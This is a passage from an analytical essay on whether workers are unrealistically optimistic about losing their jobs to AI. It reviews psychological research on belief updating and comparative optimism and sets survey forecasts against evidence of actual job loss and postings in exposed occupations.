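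Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. First we work out how her own odds compare with the odds she assigned to others:

L = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

Her new odds are then L × b / (1 − b), where b is the true rate for bookkeepers. With a p of 10% and a q of 30%, L is about 0.26. If b is 20%, her estimate of her own risk should fall from 10% to about 6%. The original scoring would count this as a move in the wrong direction, although she has reasoned correctly. If b is 40%, her estimate should rise only to about 15%, even though the statistic is 30 points above her first estimate. Someone with good reasons to think herself safer than her colleagues should not move far towards their average.

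Shah and colleagues also ran the task with pleasant events. They reasoned that if the task's design produced the asymmetry, it should make people appear pessimistic about these events. They found this pattern, and reported no evidence of optimistic updating after applying several analyses to five experiments.

In *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied that the scoring problem affected few trials, since the asymmetry had remained in two earlier studies that accounted for participants' beliefs about other people. They also objected to a simulation in which Shah and colleagues had set L at 0.70 on average. The average in Garrett and Sharot's own data was 1.12, not significantly different from 1, the value at which perfectly rational people show no asymmetry. Reliable statistics hardly exist for pleasant events like receiving a present, so Shah and colleagues had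 made some up. Most of the rates in two of their other experiments were low, and Garrett and Sharot showed that low rates produce the same reversal even when a computer picks the answers at random.

They ran a new experiment with 142 young Americans, using everyday events that might happen in the coming month. For unpleasant events, participants moved their estimates by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, the figures were 8.7 and 7.8. Both differences were statistically significant, but the one for pleasant events was less than a point.

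Other laboratories have since partly supported the original finding. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, reused half of the events from Shah and colleagues' experiments with more balanced statistics and again found optimistic updating. Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues (2022), in *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?*, found it for unpleasant events among healthy participants but not among people with depression. Their results for pleasant events were inconclusive. Punit Shah, one of the critics, co-authored the 2022 study, which makes it more persuasive than a replication by the original team.

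The critics, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), also reported in *Optimism where there is none* that people update asymmetrically even for neutral events, where there is nothing to be optimistic about. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, did not find this asymmetry in a new sample of 100 people or in most of their analyses of the critics' data. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* instead emphasises conservatism, a general tendency to revise beliefs too little.

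People probably learn somewhat more from good news about unpleasant events than from bad news, but the effect can be small and varies with circumstances. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* reports that 47% of 604 participants gave more weight to good news about the climate and 33% gave more weight to bad news. According to *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, the asymmetry disappeared among people tested during the strict lockdown of spring 2020 and had returned by June 2022.

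The pandemic result suggests that workers might lose the bias when layoffs come close. Their worry would then rise suddenly instead of steadily, roughly as it did in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls after 2025, but a real increase in risk would produce the same jump. The critics' objection is also harder to dismiss for jobs than for the misfortunes studied in the laboratory, because many workers think they are much safer than others. Their L is therefore well below 1, and a small response to bad news may be rational. To detect bias among them, an experimenter has to ask for q as well as p before giving them any statistics.

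### Egocentric comparison

People can also rate themselves safer than average without wanting to. Suppose a pollster asks a warehouse clerk whether she is more or less likely than the average clerk to lose her job to AI this year. She thinks only about her own job, decides she will almost certainly still have it in December, and answers "less likely", forgetting that the same is true of the average clerk.

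In *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, Kruger and Burrus tested this explanation on 50 students at the University of Illinois. The students rated their chances of experiencing each of 28 events compared with the average person on their course, from 1 (much less likely) to 7 (much more likely). Half of the events were pleasant and half unpleasant, and each half included both common and rare events.

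If wishful thinking were the only cause, the students should have rated themselves as luckier than average throughout. Instead, their answers depended mostly on how common the event was:

| | Common events | Rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.84 (such as owning a home) | −0.91 (such as owning an island) |
| Unpleasant | +0.26 (such as catching flu within four years) | −1.21 (such as a heart attack before 40) |

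The figures are distances from the midpoint of the scale, so a positive number means that students thought the event was more likely to happen to them than to the average person. They thought they were less likely than others to own an island, although most would presumably like one. They also thought they were slightly more likely than others to have common misfortunes, though the difference was statistically significant for only two of the seven misfortunes when each was tested individually. Kruger and Burrus found the same pattern in a second study with 101 students.

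The students also gave separate estimates of their own chances and the average person's, so Kruger and Burrus could see what the comparisons depended on. Comparisons rose strongly with the student's own chance (partial correlation 0.66) and fell only slightly with the average person's (−0.15). If the students had weighed both equally, the two correlations would have been about the same size.

When people compare their own chances with other people's, they give more weight to their own, partly because they know more about themselves and think of themselves first. The wording of the question also matters, because people concentrate on whatever they are asked to compare with something else. In their second study, Kruger and Burrus reversed the question for half of the students, asking how likely the average student was, compared with them, to experience each event. These students gave more weight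 to the average student's chances than to their own.

The theory predicts a large gap between workers' estimates of their own risk and other people's while job loss to AI is rare, and a smaller or even reversed one if it becomes common. The time horizon should matter for the same reason. Kruger and Burrus describe experiments by the psychologists Chambers, Windschitl and Suls in which people thought they were less likely than average to experience an event within a very short period, such as three hours, but more likely within a very long one, such as thirty years. A pollster could test this on workers by asking them to compare their risk with their colleagues' over one year and over thirty.

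However, this kind of egocentrism mainly affects direct comparisons, and most polls about AI and jobs use separate questions. When Kruger and Burrus took the difference between students' separate answers about themselves and others, they found mild optimism about common misfortunes instead of pessimism. In the second study, which used percentages, students put their own risk about 1 percentage point below the median student's for common misfortunes and about 4 points below for rare ones. Neglecting the average person therefore can't explain much of the gap in the polls.

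A related mistake can occur when people rate their own chances and other people's in separate questions. In a second study, Weinstein had students list the factors that influenced their own chances of eight events, then showed the lists to other students. Those who read the lists became less optimistic about the same events but remained optimistic overall. They had apparently been counting their own advantages without realising that others had advantages too. A bookkeeper may likewise consider how much her clients trust her but forget that other bookkeepers have trusting clients too.

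### The third-person effect and the news

In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect, people's tendency to think that persuasive or harmful messages influence others more than themselves. Ford notes that dozens of studies have confirmed it and that researchers generally attribute it to a wish to think well of oneself. For automation, it would predict a stable gap between the risk workers see to other people's jobs and to their own, and this gap would depend little on a worker's occupation or experience of AI. The Polish survey, in which people saw more danger from AI the further away its victims were, shows a similar pattern.

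Davison's third-person effect only partly applies to job loss, however. People can resist a misleading advertisement, and someone who thinks she is harder to fool than others is trusting her own judgement. But employers decide whom to dismiss, and good judgement does little to protect a worker from a manager who wants to cut costs. The effect may explain how workers react to coverage of AI better than it explains how they assess their employers' plans.

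Workers also learn about the economy and about their own jobs from different sources. As Ford points out, news and public debate are full of warnings about mass displacement, but a typical worker has no concrete idea of how AI would take over her own tasks. He connects this with the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A worker who has read about layoffs at ten companies can easily imagine more, but job losses to software in her own office are harder to picture if none have happened there.

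Experienced workers also learn things on the job that headlines leave out. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that they use it without being able to state it fully. A hospital receptionist may know which patients will miss an appointment unless she phones them, and which doctor always runs late. She has no such knowledge of a paralegal's work, so it may look to her like reading and writing documents, which journalists say AI does well.

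Here the error, if there is one, could lie in q. The receptionist may be right about her own job but too pessimistic about the paralegal's because she can't see its tacit parts, while the paralegal makes the same mistake about receptionists. Each would then think the other in more danger without being optimistic about themselves. This account predicts that the gap should shrink when people judge jobs they know well, such as one they used to do. It also predicts that people's forecasts about jobs in general will follow the headlines, while forecasts about their own jobs will follow events at work. Bracha and colleagues found that workers have a fair idea of how their industry uses AI, which gives some support to the prediction about their own jobs.

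### "My job needs a human"

Tacit knowledge is a good reason for workers to think their job needs a human, but it is also a convenient one. Frank Goethals and Jennifer Ziegelmayer of the French business school IESEG interviewed employees in various companies and roles who saw automation as a possible threat. According to IESEG's *Workplace automation*, a summary of their 2022 article, the employees generally thought that other roles were more at risk than their own, or that they were less at risk than others in the same role.

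Workers may believe that their occupation is safer than others, or that their own job is safer than the same job held by someone else, and the two beliefs need different justifications. A receptionist who thinks paralegals are in more danger may know something about reception work that outsiders don't. But if she thinks other receptionists are in more danger, that knowledge doesn't justify her belief, because they have it too. To be right, she would need to be better at the job than they are, or work for an employer less interested in automation. Either could be true of one receptionist, but not of most receptionists at once.

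Goethals and Ziegelmayer use terror management theory to explain why people reassure themselves that their jobs are safe. Psychologists developed the theory in the 1980s to explain how people live normally despite knowing that they will die. It holds that self-esteem, a stable view of the world and close relationships keep the fear of death in check. Work supports all three, so a threat to someone's job might trigger the same defences. In an experiment, exposing people to the threat of job automation lowered their self-esteem, their faith in their view of the world and their trust that they could rely on others, and raised their anxiety. The effects soon faded, and the researchers concluded that people had restored their defences by convincing themselves that their jobs could not be automated.

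Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that believing "my job needs a human" can be a way of coping with fear. The belief may still be correct, and Goethals and Ziegelmayer did not try to establish which jobs machines could do.

Automation may also threaten people's pride less than the theory requires. Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, describes research by Armin Granulo and colleagues on nearly 2,000 people in North America and Europe. When participants imagined a company replacing other people, 67% preferred human replacements to robots, but only 40% did when they imagined losing their own job. They found replacement by a robot less threatening to their identity than replacement by a person, perhaps because few people measure their worth against a machine. If so, workers have less need to deny the risk from software than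 the risk from a more able colleague. However, the participants reacted to an imagined dismissal and did not estimate how likely one was.

A worker who is right that her job needs a human may still overestimate how safe it is. If software handles the routine calls, a clinic may still need receptionists for the difficult ones, but two instead of four. Her own risk depends on how many people the remaining work would occupy and whether her employer would keep her.

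### Contact with AI

In his analysis of the December 2022 Pew survey, Ford tried to separate some of these explanations by comparing people who interacted with AI often with people who did not. His final sample was 5,145 employed adults. For each of them he recorded three yes-or-no answers as 1 or 0: whether they expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally (s), whether they expected a major impact on themselves (r), and whether they interacted with AI at least several times a day (h). He then estimated

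r = θs + λh + δ(s × h) + controls + error

The controls included age, income, education, race, region and industry. Ford also reweighted the light users to match the heavy users on these characteristics.

Ford's translation rate, θ, measures how much more likely workers are to expect a major impact on themselves if they expect one on workers generally. Among light users, the model predicts that 49% of those who expected a major general impact expected a major personal one, compared with 9% of those who did not, which gives a translation rate of 0.40. For heavy users the predicted shares are 59% and 9%, so the rate is 0.50. In his introduction Ford gives the rates as about 0.41 and 0.51. In the results section he describes a rise from 0.49 to 0.59, but those figures are predicted shares, not translation rates.

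The coefficient δ is the difference between the two groups' rates, and Ford uses its sign to choose between three explanations:

| Explanation | What contact with AI does | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Makes a distant risk concrete and easier to imagine | δ > 0 |
| Motivated reasoning | Shows workers AI's failings, which they use to reassure themselves | δ < 0 |
| Fixed disposition, such as the third-person effect | Nothing | δ = 0 |

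Ford found a δ of 0.10 with the reweighted data and 0.12 with Pew's ordinary weights, both highly significant. Heavy users who did not expect a major impact on workers in general were no more likely than light users to expect one on themselves. Ford concludes that salience explains the pattern and that the gap is "held in place by inexperience". He expects the rest of the workforce to come to share heavy users' expectations as more people use AI.

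Ford cautions that a translation rate below 1 does not show bias, since workers who judge their different risks perfectly could also produce one. He also acknowledges that heavy users may hold jobs in which AI is a greater threat, and that people who already connect AI with their work may use it more for that reason. His controls show that personal expectations vary in sensible ways. At the same level of general concern, workers aged 65 and over were 20 points less likely than those under 30 to expect a major impact on themselves within twenty years, and workers in information technology were 16 points more likely to expect one than those in hospitality.

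A more serious problem is that Pew asked how often respondents interacted with AI, not how much they used it. The question in Pew Research Center (2023) was "Just your impression, how often do you interact with artificial intelligence (AI)?" Just before this block of questions, the questionnaire describes AI as designed to learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Someone could truthfully answer "several times a day" because of a spam filter and a music playlist. The survey also began less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut, according to Virtualization Review's *AI in the Workplace* (2023). Ford's argument depends on heavy users having watched chatbots succeed and fail at tasks they do themselves, and few can have spent long doing so by then.

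The answers also depend on whether people recognise AI when they encounter it. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) analysed the same survey, which included a six-question quiz on everyday uses of AI. Of those who got all six right, 44% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 12% of those who got two or fewer right. Two people with the same phone and email service could therefore fall on opposite sides of Ford's line because only one knows that email services use AI to catch spam. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) treats chatbot use and how often people think they interact with AI as separate topics.

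Ford's other measure, a "major impact", also includes changes that workers may welcome. In the same survey, Pew Research Center (2023) asked all adults whether AI in the workplace would help or hurt. For workers generally, 32% said it would hurt more than help, 13% said it would help more than hurt, and 22% weren't sure. For themselves, 15% said it would hurt more, 16% said it would help more, and 38% weren't sure. Some of the self-other gap may therefore reflect uncertainty rather than a belief that one is safe.

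A positive δ does not rule out motivated reasoning either, since salience and motivated reasoning could operate at once, with salience the stronger. Answering habits could also produce a positive δ. Some respondents tend to choose strong answers, and they would be more likely to say "major impact" twice and to say that they interact with AI "almost constantly". That would raise the translation rate among heavy users even if contact with AI had no effect on anyone's beliefs.

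Ford found that workers who noticed more AI around them in late 2022 were more likely to expect the same scale of impact on themselves as on others. Salience could explain this, but so could better knowledge of AI, which Barrera-Jimenez and colleagues found to be associated with a smaller gap. Ford's finding provides little evidence about how regularly using a chatbot at work affects a person's forecasts.

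Some evidence counts against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people feel their own jobs are threatened. Kennedy and colleagues found that 31% of people with high awareness of AI were more concerned than excited about its growing role in daily life, compared with 42% of those with low awareness. The Economic Innovation Group's AI users had a smaller gap than non-users, as Ford would predict, but only because they were much less worried about jobs in general. Gallup's frequent AI users fit his account better because they were more afraid of displacement.

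## When a gap can exist without anyone being wrong

A poll can show a wide gap between workers' fears for themselves and their expectations for others even when every respondent has judged both correctly. Suppose ten industries employ 100 workers each, and over the next year six of them cut five jobs each because of AI while the other four cut none. If a pollster asks all 1,000 workers beforehand whether they expect AI layoffs in their industry, the 600 in the six industries will correctly say yes. But only 30 people, or 3% of all workers, will lose their jobs, and even in the six industries each worker's risk is just 5%. With risks this low, the pollster will find that 60% of workers expect layoffs in their industry but hardly any fear being laid off themselves.

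Workers who expect even one layoff in their industry would answer yes to the industry question. If the six industries had cut fifty jobs each, the same 60% would have said yes, but half of those workers would have been about to lose their jobs and seriously wrong to be calm. The poll results would be the same in both cases. Bracha and colleagues asked a question of this kind, so the Boston Fed's figures (60% expecting layoffs or fewer workers in their industry, 10% strongly worried about their own job) fit either case.

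The larger the group in the question, the more easily it crosses the threshold. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,000 people in the United States in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026. Their questionnaire asks for the probability that the respondent will lose her job to generative AI within two years, and then for the probability that "at least one" of her coworkers will. If everyone in an office runs a 5% risk, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n coworkers will go is

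1 − 0.95ⁿ

which comes to 23% for five coworkers, 64% for twenty and 99% for a hundred. A worker with twenty coworkers should therefore answer 5% to the first question and 64% to the second, although she thinks herself exactly as vulnerable as they are. Real layoffs tend to come in batches, which makes the second figure lower than this, but it will usually still be well above 5%.

### Unequal risks

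Most workers can be right to think that they are less likely than average to lose their job to AI. If 80 out of 100 workers each have a 2% chance of losing their job to AI and the other 20 each have a 42% chance, the average risk is (80 × 2% + 20 × 42%) ÷ 100, or 10%. When a pollster asks whether they are more or less likely than average to lose their job, 80% of them can correctly answer "less likely". Similarly, Harris and colleagues note that a non-smoker is right to put her risk of lung cancer below the average person's, because the average includes smokers.

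The self-other gap, G, also depends on how the pollster summarises it. If all 100 workers know their own risk and the average, 80 of them have a G of 8 percentage points (10 − 2) and the other 20 have a G of −32 (10 − 42). A pollster who reports what most workers think will find comparative optimism, but one who reports the mean will find none, because the 100 gaps average to zero.

Workers' own estimates are at least as lopsided as this. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, people who did not use generative AI at work put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 18% on average, but 53% of them put it below 5%. These workers may have been too hopeful, or they may have been right, like the 80 workers above. Ford argues that the size of the gap cannot identify bias because nobody has observed each worker's true risk.

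### The averaging test

Errors in a group are easier to detect than errors in one person. Suppose n workers have true chances p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ of losing their jobs to AI within two years. The number who can be expected to lose them is the sum of these chances, so the expected share is

b = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

which is simply the average of the individual chances. If every worker states her own chance accurately, the stated chances must average b, however unequal they are. An accurate forecast of the share of workers who will lose their jobs is also b. So if the workers are representative, and both questions cover the same event over the same period, the average own-job forecast and the average general forecast should be equal.

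Suppose workers put the risk of losing a job to automation at an average of 10% for themselves and 30% for workers in general. At least one of these averages must be wrong, but comparing them cannot show which. If 30% of workers go on to lose their jobs, they underestimated their own risk and were right about everyone else's. If 10% do, they were right about their own risk and overestimated everyone else's. If 20% do, they underestimated their own and overestimated everyone else's. If only 3% do, they overestimated both, though their own by less.

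A pollster can make the comparison without knowing b, as soon as the answers come in. Deciding which set of answers is wrong requires waiting to see who loses their job. Even then, one period may mislead, because many workers' jobs can depend on the same event, such as the release of a much better AI system. Fair odds will then look too low if the event happens and too high if it doesn't.

Equal averages don't prove that workers know their own risk either, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. If all 100 workers in the earlier example answered 10% for themselves and 10% for others, they would pass the test. Yet 80 of them would be overestimating their own risk fivefold, and the other 20 would be unprepared for a true risk of 42%.

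A gap can also appear when everyone's forecast is accurate, most obviously when the sample leaves out the people in most danger. If the pollster reaches all 80 of the safer workers but only 10 of the 20 at high risk, accurate own-job forecasts will average 6.4%, while an accurate forecast for the whole workforce is still 10%. This could easily happen if the first people to lose their jobs drop out of surveys of "workers". A sample can also leave out safer workers. Hartley and colleagues ended the interview for anyone who had not heard of generative AI, and many of those people probably have jobs that it hardly affects. The researchers weighted their sample to match the working population by characteristics such as age, education and race, but this does not correct for differences in exposure between people who share those characteristics.

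Rounding can also distort the answers. People who have no idea how likely something is often answer 50%, and people who think it very unlikely may answer 0%. Suppose 100 workers all face a 2% risk, 90 of them give that answer, and ten answer 50% because they don't know. The average is 6.8%, more than three times the true risk. If the 90 had all rounded down to 0%, the average would have been 5%. These distortions may affect the two questions differently. A worker who knows her own office well but has no view on the national economy may answer 0% for herself and 50% for everyone else, and that 50-point gap may mostly reflect her lack of knowledge about the economy.

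Even the wording of the general question can change the answer. In research described in *Thinking About Others versus Another* (2014), the psychologists Critcher and Dunning asked what percentage of American students had been entirely honest in their academic work over the past month. The average answer was 48%. When they asked how likely it was that one randomly chosen student had been, the average was 62%. With no other information about the student, the two answers should have been the same. If people are similarly generous about a single worker's prospects, asking about "a randomly chosen bookkeeper" instead of "bookkeepers" could shrink the gap without changing anyone's view of her own job.

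### Harris and Hahn's critique

Psychologists had relied on the logic of averages for decades before anyone applied it to AI. On the direct method's scale of −3 to +3, they took a group mean below zero for an unpleasant event as evidence of bias. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events: a cautionary note* (2011), Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that people with no bias could produce the usual results, because of the scales and samples researchers used and because very bad events are rare. They identified three ways this could happen, which Harris and colleagues explain in their later paper.

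The first is scale attenuation, meaning that the answer scale is too short for the differences it has to record. Imagine people who know their own future, and an illness that 6% of them will get. Those 6% circle +3. The other 94% know that they are at less risk than average, and modestly circle −1. The mean is

0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

and a researcher would call the group optimistic, though everyone in it knows the truth. To balance the answers, the unlucky 6% would have to circle a number almost 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, about +16 on a scale that stops at +3. There is some evidence that this matters in practice. Harris and colleagues cite an experiment by Otten and van der Pligt in which people appeared more optimistic on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100.

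A longer scale does not prevent minority undersampling. If 6% of the population will get the illness, a random sample of 100 will contain six of them on average, but it is more likely to contain fewer than six (a 44% chance) than more (39%). The typical small study therefore includes too few people who will get ill, which makes its participants look slightly too optimistic. Occasional samples with many such people offset this across a large number of studies, so the problem is most serious for anyone relying on one small survey. For workers, this would affect results for single industries more than a national poll of thousands.

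Base-rate regression is the most relevant of the three to jobs, because it also affects separate questions about oneself and others. People make errors when they estimate how common an event is, and they tend to overestimate rare events because there is more room to guess too high than too low. If the true rate is 3%, a guess can be at most 3 points too low but up to 97 points too high. People then adjust their estimate for what they know about themselves, and even if they do this perfectly, they will look comparatively optimistic.

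Suppose that 100 of 1,000 bookkeepers will lose their jobs to AI, but that all of them believe the number is 200. The only clue each has about her own job is whether her employer has bought AI accounting software. The bookkeepers know that 80% of those who will lose their jobs work for employers that have bought it, compared with 20% of those who won't. By Bayes' rule, a bookkeeper whose employer has the software should put her own risk at 50%, and one whose employer doesn't should put hers at about 6%. Because only 100 will actually lose their jobs, 260 have employers with the software and 740 don't, so their forecasts for their own jobs average about 17%, below the 20% they expect for bookkeepers overall.

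These bookkeepers believe that 20% of their occupation will lose their jobs, give themselves a 17% chance on average, and face a true average risk of 10%. They are both comparatively optimistic and too pessimistic about themselves, a combination that Harris and colleagues note Moore and Small also found. The bookkeepers rightly fail the averaging test because they overestimate how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs, but their reasoning about themselves is faultless. The gap here is only 3 points, far less than the differences in most polls, but a better clue would widen it. If every bookkeeper knew for certain whether her job would go, the own-job forecasts would average exactly 10% and the gap could reach 10 points. Good private information about one's own job, combined with an exaggerated idea of the danger to others, can produce a substantial gap without wishful thinking.

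### The replies

If these artefacts explain the usual findings, people should appear pessimistic about rare pleasant events, since most of them won't experience those either. Harris and colleagues found this in the first of their five studies. Once they controlled for how common each event was, its desirability did not help predict people's answers. But egocentric comparison would also produce this pattern, and Kruger and Burrus had used it to explain their own similar results. The finding therefore counts against wishful thinking but fits both of the other explanations.

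In their last two studies, Harris and colleagues avoided comparison scales. They told some participants that they themselves might lose £5 and others that someone else might, and asked how likely the loss was. Both groups got the same information about the odds, which was vague enough to allow optimism. In one study, the two groups gave about the same estimates. In the other, participants thought the loss more likely when the money was their own.

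Weinstein himself was among those who defended the idea of unrealistic optimism, in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013), written with James Shepperd and two other psychologists. They replied that the criticisms applied mainly to one type of evidence, in which researchers infer bias from a whole group's comparisons with the average person. Someone can also be too optimistic in absolute terms, for example by giving herself a 5% risk when a suitable benchmark puts it at 20%. Identifying that error requires neither a short scale nor a comparison with the average person. Even for group comparisons, Shepperd and his co-authors thought the problems were much less serious than they might seem.

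Harris and colleagues accepted that their critique directly challenges only group comparisons, but added that most research on optimism uses them and that, in their view, researchers have overstated the evidence for other types of optimism too. They also acknowledged that their own experiments were limited because participants received all the relevant information, whereas in life people have to look for it and may look where they expect to find comfort. A worker can avoid articles about AI in her trade and then reason correctly from the ones she has read. The £5 experiments could not have detected that kind of optimism, and it may be the kind that matters most for a threat that develops over years.

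When applied to workers, the critique weakens the old psychological evidence more than the recent polls, because few of the polls use a scale from −3 to +3. Shepperd and his co-authors' reply is also harder to apply to job loss. A doctor can often estimate a patient's risk of heart disease from her age, blood pressure and habits, and compare it with the patient's own estimate, but no one has a comparably well-tested way to calculate a bookkeeper's chance of losing her job to AI.

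### Which surveys allow the test

None of the main surveys of workers' fears supplies both averages the test requires. Hartley and colleagues come closest. They asked workers to forecast, as a percentage, the risk to their own jobs from a named cause over the next two years, and the average answer was 20%. They asked both users and non-users of AI only in the final wave. Earlier, they asked only people who used AI at work, whose average was higher (25%). They have no comparable forecast for jobs in general, because they asked about the probability that "at least one" coworker would go, which depends on how many coworkers a person has.

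The Pew questions that Ford analysed offered a choice of impacts (major, minor or none) instead of a percentage. In his sample, 71% expected a major impact on workers generally and 40% expected one on themselves. Suppose AI has a major impact on exactly 40% of workers. The 40% who expected one on themselves would then match the share of workers affected. The 71% would also be right, because a technology that has a major impact on four workers in ten has surely had a major impact on workers generally.

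*What is Work For?* is also ruled out because it uses verbal answers and composite scores, not probabilities that can be averaged. The polls by Quinnipiac University, Ipsos and the Economic Innovation Group are ruled out because they don't provide such probabilities either. Barrera-Jimenez and colleagues' study has the further problem that it recruited its sample through social media.

In a March 2024 survey, Anil Menon, a professor at the University of California, Merced, and his co-author asked people when their own jobs and other people's would be automated, according to the university. Unlike most polls, the survey used the same event and unit of time in both questions. But a single date for other people's jobs could mean the year when the first of those jobs is automated, or half of them, or the last. If the question specified half, researchers could compare the typical answer with the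 year by which half of the respondents expected their own jobs to be automated. They would have to use only the control group, because the other three groups had first read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060.

Hartley and colleagues could complete the test by asking one more question: out of every 100 workers in the country, how many will lose their jobs to generative AI in the next two years? If the answers also averaged 20, workers as a group would show no comparative optimism, even if most of them thought they were safer than average.

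## How workers' forecasts compare with actual job loss

American workers estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, but far fewer have lost one to it so far. YouGov surveyed 1,250 of them for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in July and August 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 95% said they had not, and the rest were unsure, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Workers who think they are safer than other people may therefore still overestimate their own risk.

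Nobody knows exactly how many jobs AI has eliminated. Companies attributed about 208,000 layoffs to it between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis that Wilkins (2026) describes in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*. If Dixon's sample is representative, the 3% who reported losing a job to AI would amount to nearly five million people in a workforce of roughly 160 million, more than twenty times as many. Companies do not announce every dismissal, and they may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Workers may not know why they lost a job, and a survey of workers may miss people who are still looking for a new one. But even double Dixon's figure would be 6% over more than three years, well below the forecast of 20% over two.

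### The survey behind the 20%

The 20% figure comes from Hartley and colleagues, who recruited their 25,146 respondents through the survey company Dynata. Respondents had to decide what counted as losing a job "due to" generative AI. A translator might count only being replaced by software, or she might also count losing her job because her agency closed after its clients began using software themselves.

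Workers' average estimate of their risk of job loss is much higher than the typical answer. Most non-users and 40% of the workers who used AI put their risk below 5%. Another 10% of users put theirs above 50%. High answers like these pull the average up, so a minority of very worried workers accounts for much of the apparent pessimism.

Among workers who used AI, those who used it more were also more afraid of it. An extra ten hours of use a week was associated with a stated risk 3.2 percentage points higher, after controlling for age, gender, race, education and broad occupation. Hartley and colleagues also split the users at the median level of fear. The less fearful half were more likely to use AI for writing (48% against 34%), while the more fearful half were more likely to use it for programming (17% against 13%), mathematics and designing technology.

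The economists' explanation is that people learn what AI can do by watching it work. A lawyer who has it polish a letter sees a helpful assistant, while a programmer who has it write a whole program sees it do the core of her job. Lawyers who used AI put their risk at 11% on average and software developers at 26%, although the survey included only 69 lawyers. The explanation fits less well with two other tasks that fearful workers reported more often, speaking and maintaining equipment. The cause could also run the other way, if people who feel threatened use AI more to keep up, or if employers planning to cut staff push the remaining workers to use it.

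### Job loss from all causes

Hartley and colleagues conclude that the 20% forecast slightly exceeds workers' actual two-year risk of losing a job for any reason. If the forecast is right and other causes of job loss continue as before, AI would roughly double the total risk.

The comparison depends heavily on what counts as losing a job. Elsewhere in their July 2026 draft, Hartley and colleagues put the actual rate at 16% in a single year, using a large government survey. A yearly risk of 16% compounds to

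1 − 0.84² = 29%

over two years, unless many of the same people lose jobs in both. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used a narrower definition that excluded people who quit or retired. He found that 3.1% of a sample of mostly older American workers lost their jobs within a year, or about 6% over two years at the same rate. The 20% forecast for AI alone is therefore about two-thirds of all job loss by the broad measure and more than three times all job loss by the narrow one.

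If 20% of workers lost their jobs to AI over two years, about 0.9% would lose them each month. About 1.1% of American workers now move from a job into unemployment each month for any reason. AI alone would have to put almost as many people out of work as all current causes combined, and nothing on that scale had happened by mid-2026.

### Job postings and layoffs in exposed occupations

To check whether workers' fears had come true, Hartley and colleagues compared occupations that differ in their exposure to AI. Their main score estimates how far a language model could help with an occupation's tasks by at least halving the time they take without lowering quality. They then used a method called difference-in-differences. If job postings for accountants fell by 10% after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and those for roofers fell by 6%, the accountants' extra four points might be due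 to AI. The economists applied the same idea to 85 groups of occupations at once:

outcome = occupation effect + month effect + β × (exposure × after) + error

The occupation effect controls for lasting differences between jobs, and the month effect controls for anything that affects every occupation at the same time, such as a recession. "After" is 1 from December 2022 onwards and 0 before. β measures how much worse or better the more exposed occupations did once ChatGPT was available. It captures AI's effect only if all occupations would otherwise have followed parallel paths.

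To make the results easier to read, Hartley and colleagues converted exposure into the share of workers it predicts will use AI. They did not use the actual share because struggling firms may push their staff to use AI, which would make AI look like the cause of the firms' troubles. An occupation with predicted use ten percentage points higher had 2.7% fewer job postings (standard error 2.7), and its workers were 0.14 percentage points more likely to move into unemployment each month (standard error 0.12). Neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. The economists conclude that the fears "are not borne out" and say they can rule out anything close to the displacement people worry about.

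That conclusion is too strong for layoffs. Workers in the more exposed half of occupations put their risk at 21%, compared with 16% in the less exposed half. If both forecasts were exactly right, the method would have to detect a difference of 5 points over two years, or about 0.2 points a month. Hartley and colleagues estimated a difference of 0.20 points a month between the most and least exposed quarters of occupations, with a standard error of 0.19. The two comparisons divide occupations differently, but the estimate is consistent with both no effect and an effect as large as workers expect. The method would also miss any AI layoffs that hit all occupations equally, because the month effect would absorb them.

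*How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) estimates how employment growth varied with AI across 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025. The estimate is slightly negative, but the interval around it extends both above zero and further below. A finding of "no significant effect" can therefore be consistent with a fair number of lost jobs.

The result for postings also depends on which exposure score is used. When Hartley and colleagues switched to a score from the AI company Anthropic, a ten-point increase in predicted use was associated with a highly significant 11% fall in postings. They give this result less weight because the score relies largely on how people already use AI, and firms that are cutting back may be the most eager to use it. The concern is reasonable, but their main result is clearly less settled than the phrase "not borne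 out" implies.

### Comparatively optimistic and absolutely pessimistic

Workers can rate themselves safer than others and still overestimate their own risk. If p is their own-job forecast, q their forecast for others and b the share who actually lose their jobs, their error about everyone else splits into two parts:

q − b = (q − p) + (p − b)

Workers who seem complacent because they rate their own risk below their colleagues' may still be overestimating it. Suppose workers expect 30% of their colleagues to lose their jobs and put their own risk at 20% on average, but only 5% actually lose their jobs. They overestimate the risk to colleagues by 25 percentage points. They overestimate their own risk by 15 points, and the remaining 10 are the self-other gap.

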